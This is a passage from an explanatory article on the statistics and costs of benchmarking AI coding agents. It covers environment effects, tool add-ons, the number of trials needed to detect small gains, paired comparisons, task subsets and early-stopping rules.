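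A *language server*, the program that underlines mistakes in a code editor, can also report them to the agent while it works. An agent on a developer's laptop with a language server may correct a type error immediately, while the same agent in a bare container without one finds the error only when the build fails. Automatic updates can also change the harness between runs two days apart without anyone noticing.

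Mastykarz gives no measurements of these effects, so their size is uncertain. They matter most when trials with and without an add-on run on different machines or in different weeks. Microsoft recommends using containers with fixed versions and neutral folder names, and recording the operating system, tools, model, harness and language server with every result. An add-on may still fail in some containers. In one JetBrains task, rtk couldn't start because the container's system library was too old.

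### Where these tests could miss a real saving

Tool makers can fairly object that the relevant code is easy to find in most test tasks. Sourcegraph, which sells code search, tested its own MCP server on 288 tasks. With it, the agent found relevant files more reliably but completed no more tasks. The server cut costs by 15 to 51% on tasks where the ordinary agent had to search widely, but added $0.15 on average where the ordinary agent needed no more than seven searches. About 74% of the tasks were solvable with plain text search, so an average over all tasks greatly understates the saving on those that need wide searches.

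But grouping tasks this way exaggerates the saving. An ordinary agent sometimes searches widely just by chance, and its next trial would probably use fewer tokens even without the server. Sorting the tasks by a separate set of baseline trials would remove this bias.

Code search may also help when names are ambiguous. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared text search with language server lookups. In Hono, where function names such as `html` and `stream` also appear in comments and unrelated code, the lookups saved 12% of tokens and produced more accurate lists of callers. On another project, where agents had to find the file to change, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 26% fewer tokens with the lookups, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. That comparison covered six tasks with three trials each.

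A test of single tasks can't show savings that build up over time. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) presents a system that uses experience from earlier tasks in the same project to control an agent's costs. In its developers' test, most projects cost more at first, but all were cheaper by the sixth task, and total savings reached 17 to 32%.

Some tools may be useful mainly for preventing very long searches. On the broadest question in the CodeGraph test, the agent made 14, 23, 52 and 52 tool calls without the server and 5 to 9 with it. Four trials are too few to estimate how often such searches happen, but a team that pays for thousands of tasks would notice the difference.

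Compressors affect a small part of the bill, and removing unused tool descriptions could save much more. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents*, removing them saved 20 to 33 times as many tokens as compressing file contents. GitHub found that unused MCP tools were the most common source of waste in its automated agents.

Skill files may be most valuable in projects with conventions that a model can't guess. Giampieri built a small project with four such conventions and had a system write four sets of instructions from a simulated developer's corrections. On new tasks that depended on the conventions, the instructions raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate by 55 points on average. One set raised Haiku's pass rate by 67 points but raised the stronger Claude Sonnet 5's by only about 6. Sonnet already followed most of the conventions without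 it.

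## What a large enough trial costs

A test with thousands of trials could settle many questions that five tasks leave open, but it is expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified, which used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per trial. Detecting a 1-point gain between two agents takes 36 runs of each, which at that rate would use about 15 billion tokens. Detecting a 2-point gain takes nine runs of each and would use just under 4 billion.

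### The bill for one comparison

New input, cached input and output tokens have different prices, so converting these totals into dollars requires an assumption about how many of each a trial uses. With about 31 model calls per trial, the average call processes roughly 14,000 tokens, mostly conversation that the harness resends. A conversation that grows evenly from 1,000 to 26,000 tokens would give about the right total, so this estimate assumes 416,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens per trial. With a prompt cache, 390,000 of the input tokens come from the cache and 26,000 are new.

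Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads. The hosting company Yotta Labs (2026) gives off-peak rates of $0.15, $0.60 and $0.003 for the same three categories on the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Real gain to detect | Trials of both agents | V4.1 Flash, cached | V4.1 Flash, no cache | Fable 5.2, cached | Fable 5.2, no cache |
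|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 1,000 | $11 | $68 | $690 | $3,700 |
| 2 points | 9,000 | $100 | $620 | $6,200 | $34,000 |
| 1 point | 36,000 | $400 | $2,500 | $25,000 | $134,000 |

The bill varies about sixtyfold with the choice of model and five- or sixfold with caching. In the cached Fable figures, output accounts for $0.40 of the $0.69 per trial, so doubling the output would raise the bill by more than half. The table leaves out the cost of the sandboxes and any surcharge for writing to the cache.

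Some discounts are of limited use to evaluators. According to eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), Anthropic halves the price of Claude Opus 5 for requests sent in batches, but an agent needs each reply before it can make the next call. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists double prices for seven peak hours a day from Monday to Friday. An evaluator who runs trials only off-peak can't tell whether scores vary with the time of day. Spreading the trials evenly over the week would cost 21% more than running them all off-peak.

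### Lower prices, longer tasks

Prices for some models have fallen quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Prices for the strongest models have fallen less. Anthropic lowered the price of Fable by 20% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and it has not changed the price of Opus since Opus 4.5, which cost a third as much as its predecessor, Opus 4.1.

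Meanwhile, the tasks have become much longer. Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens for its entry on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. Each entry ran five trials on each of the 66 tasks, so Opus 5 averaged about 20 million tokens per trial and Sonnet 5 about 65 million. Opus 5 used 46 times as many tokens per trial as the agents in the SWE-bench experiment, and Sonnet 5's entry used almost as many tokens as all 60,000 trials in that experiment combined.

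The cost of a trial can also grow faster than its length, because the harness resends the whole conversation so far with each call. If the trial in the example had 310 calls instead of 31, new input and output would grow tenfold, but cached input would grow about a hundredfold. The price with Fable 5.2 would rise about twentyfold, from $0.69 to about $14, and cache reads would account for more than half of it. DeepSeek (2026) also notes that cache reads often make up a large share of an agent's costs. A harness that compacts the conversation avoids some of this growth.

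At Opus 5's list prices, its leaderboard entry would cost at least $3,250, even if every token were a cache read. If 2% of the tokens were new input and 1% output, it would cost about $5,400.

That covers the usual five trials per task. To detect a 2-point difference between two such agents on the same 66 tasks, an evaluator would need about 50 trials per task, assuming both vary as much from run to run as Claude Opus 5.5 did. This would cost roughly $110,000, compared with $6,200 to detect a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified with Fable 5.2. Lower prices have made the older benchmark affordable to repeat, but its tasks are now too easy for its scores to distinguish the best agents. On the newer benchmark, the cost of the extra tokens outweighs the price cuts for top models.

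The same number of tokens would cost only about $1,500 with V4.1 Flash. Researchers who want to study run-to-run variation or test a method of analysis can do much of that work with a cheap model, but they can't assume that a prompt or add-on will have the same effect on an expensive one.

Cheap models may also change during a long experiment. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that from September 14, requests for V4 Pro would go to the newer Flash model at its lower price. A researcher halfway through 36 runs of V4 Pro would have ended up testing two models. On October 17, DeepSeek replaced V4.1 Flash with an updated version under the same name. Researchers can avoid such changes by running the published weights themselves, but Yotta Labs says that V4.1 Flash in practice needs a machine with eight GPUs.

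### Who can afford to repeat a benchmark

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an independent evaluation of nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 trials at a total cost of about $40,000. That averages $1.84 per trial, but the models' prices differed by a factor of more than 100.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) points out that this budget paid for only one run of each setup. Five runs of each would have cost about $200,000. A single run of the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163 and a maximum of $1,600.

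Few outsiders can afford this, so model companies often help pay for the tests. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute support the Terminal-Bench leaderboard experiments. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, it saved money by averaging four runs on GPQA-Diamond instead of the usual 8 to 32. OpenRouter, one of the services in the comparison, donated the credits, though Epoch AI kept full editorial control.

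Such support gives sponsors some influence over which models get tested and how often, though it doesn't show that the results are biased. It also puts outsiders at a disadvantage in checking claims of small improvements. If a company reports a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, somebody with $1,000 can run the old and new versions about once each with Fable 5.2. That could expose a claim that is wrong by six points or more, but it can't confirm or refute a 2-point improvement.

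Published trial records reduce this disadvantage, because anyone can recount passes, look for crashes and calculate error bars without paying for new tokens. Kapoor and colleagues share all their logs, and Terminal-Bench stores its results publicly. But readers can't tell from the records whether a new run would give the same score.

### How many runs recent papers report

Recent benchmark papers often acknowledge noise but still run most agents only once. *Accelerate Bench* ranks 16 agents on 32 tasks from a single run each, and runs two of the agents twice more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 67.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 49.2%. Sonnet 5.5's lead over every non-Claude agent holds after accounting for the choice of tasks, but below the top two, no agent can be distinguished from the one ranked next to it. The paper warns that one run is not enough to rank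 agents that score a few points apart.

In EvoWeb, Nukrai and colleagues ran seven commercial models three times each and seven open models once each. Claude Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3 scored 0.010 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and EvoWeb declines to rank one above the other.

Model prices alone don't explain why the open models got fewer runs. At the paper's cost per application, two more runs of all seven would have cost about $1,250, less than the three runs of Fable 5 (about $1,380). The researchers served six of the seven on their own hardware, so hardware capacity may have been the limit. Testing one model's applications in a browser would also take about 20 hours on a single machine, though the team shortened this by using many machines at once.

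### Comparing agents task by task

Evaluators can get more from the trials they already have by comparing two agents on the same tasks. If A and B are the two scores, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B).

If the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents, the covariance is positive, and the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance. Miller explains that only the agents' underlying chances of solving each task are correlated. The luck in one agent's trials is independent of the luck in the other's.

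Suppose two agents each attempt 500 tasks five times, and each agent's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks. As in the first section, differences between tasks contribute 1/12 to the variance per task, and luck contributes 1/6 divided by five, or 1/30. Each agent's variance is therefore 7/60, and if the agents attempt separate sets of tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is 14/60 per task. If they attempt the same tasks and their chances have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 1/24, and subtracting twice that leaves 9/60. Dividing each variance by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with separate tasks and 1.7 with the same tasks.

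| Trials per task | Different tasks (points) | Same tasks, correlation 0.5 (points) | Same tasks, correlation 0.9 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Pairing helps most when the agents are similar, such as two versions of one harness, and when repeated trials have already removed much of the luck. In the bottom row, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller's paper gives 1/9 for this case, which doesn't follow from its own formula. The same error affects its advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference. With the correct variance, its example requires about 730 questions.

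Pairing costs nothing extra, but it requires results for each task, and both agents must have attempted the same version of the tasks. Pairing doesn't reduce the bills at the start of this section, because the run counts behind them already assume the same 500 tasks and account only for chance variation.

### More tasks or more trials

If the question is whether a gain carries over to other tasks of the same kind, new tasks are usually worth more than repeated trials, as in the first section. Miller's sample-size formula shows the trade-off. For two agents with m trials per task and a real difference of d, the number of tasks needed for 80% power is

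N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (V + 2L/m) / d².

Here V measures how much the real difference between the agents varies from task to task, and L is the average luck per trial. For two versions of one agent with a correlation of 0.9, V is 1/60 and L is 1/6. Detecting a 2-point gain then takes:

| Trials per task | Tasks | Trials of both agents | Cost with Fable 5.2, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,900 | 13,700 | $9,400 |
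| 5 | 1,600 | 16,300 | $11,200 |
| 10 | 980 | 19,600 | $13,400 |
| 50 | 460 | 45,700 | $31,400 |

If a benchmark has fewer than about 330 tasks, no number of trials per task is enough. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each agent would need 38 trials per task.

The table excludes the cost of writing the tasks. Each new task needs an environment, a tested verifier and a review, and careful reviewers still missed defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, so adding 100 more tasks from Django would help less than it predicts.

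### Leaving out uninformative tasks

Terminal-Bench drops a task once every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. On 336 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ten best leaderboard entries either all succeeded or all failed. Keeping only the other 164 tasks would reduce the number of trials needed to detect a 1-point gain from 36,000 to about 11,800. The cost would probably fall by a smaller proportion, since the remaining tasks are likely to be longer.

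Dropping tasks that every agent fails is riskier than dropping easy ones, because a better agent might be the first to solve them. But without the easy tasks, an evaluator wouldn't notice that a new prompt had broken something that used to work. Both kinds also need an occasional check, since ten agents passing a task once each doesn't prove that they will always pass it.

Ndzomga goes further and keeps only tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier attempts solved, because a task's information about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and peaks when p is 50%. The filter removed 44 to 70% of the tasks. Five tests across eight benchmarks held out individual agents, whole harnesses or later submissions. The best selection method in each test produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from the full benchmark. Absolute scores were much harder to predict,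 especially for unfamiliar harnesses.

In the least favourable test, the best method still ordered 90% of pairs correctly. But a leaderboard of 20 agents has 190 pairs, so 19 would be wrong, which is also the number of neighbouring pairs. The subset could get every close comparison wrong and still reach 90%. The subset and the full score also share the same trials, and therefore the same luck, so a fresh run of the subset would probably match the full score less well. The method doesn't suit every benchmark, either. SciCode, for example, had only four tasks in the middle range.

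A *validated subset* is instead meant to represent the whole benchmark. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, built one for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They chose tasks whose pattern of results across earlier agents resembled that of the full set, and avoided tasks that duplicated each other. To check a subset, they left out one agent at a time, selected tasks using the others, and compared the missing agent's subset score with its full score. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.95 between the two scores.

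For OSWorld, 50 of the 295 tasks were enough, which cut evaluation time by 85%. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, required 52 of 63. The method therefore saved less on the newer benchmark, where tasks are longer and savings matter more. Subsets also become outdated, because a task that distinguished between last year's agents may be easy for all of this year's.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An evaluator can save money by stopping early when the answer is clear, but only with a stopping rule fixed beforehand. Suppose two agents are equally good, and the evaluator runs each up to ten times, tests for a difference after each pair of runs, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is then about 19% instead of 5%, because any of the ten tests can produce one.

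A safer plan is to look only twice, after five and ten runs of each agent, and to count a difference as significant if the p-value at either look is below 0.029. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. If the real gain is 2 points and single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5, nearly half of these experiments can stop after five runs of each agent, and the average is about 7.7, compared with nine under the fixed plan. If there is no difference, the evaluator almost always needs all ten, one more than under the fixed plan.

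Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the gain, because evaluators are more likely to stop when chance has widened the better agent's lead. Stopping because the money has run out is harmless by comparison, provided the evaluator would have stopped at the same point whatever the scores were.

### When one run is enough

One run of each agent is enough if the difference between them is much larger than the run-to-run variation. On SWE-bench Verified, that means a difference of about six points or more for agents with a typical spread. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, a 10-point gain would usually be clear from single runs even at the stricter threshold of p < 0.001. Fewer than ten runs would have been enough to establish Devstral-2's 29-point gap between two harnesses.

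The required gap is wider on smaller benchmarks. With one trial on each of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks, it is about 14 points for agents whose scores vary as much as Claude Opus 5.5's. On *Accelerate Bench*, it is 10 to 17 points, based on the two agents with repeated runs. Sonnet 5.5's 18-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol exceeds that range, but most gaps further down the list are far below it. The evaluator has to estimate the run-to-run spread from earlier repeated runs of similar agents, because it can't be measured from a single run.

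A large gap can still come from a fault that every repetition would reproduce, so the logs are worth reading before anyone pays for more runs. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their logs and found that one harness for an airline customer-service benchmark had leaked test data to the agent. They had to exclude those trials after spending a significant sum on them.
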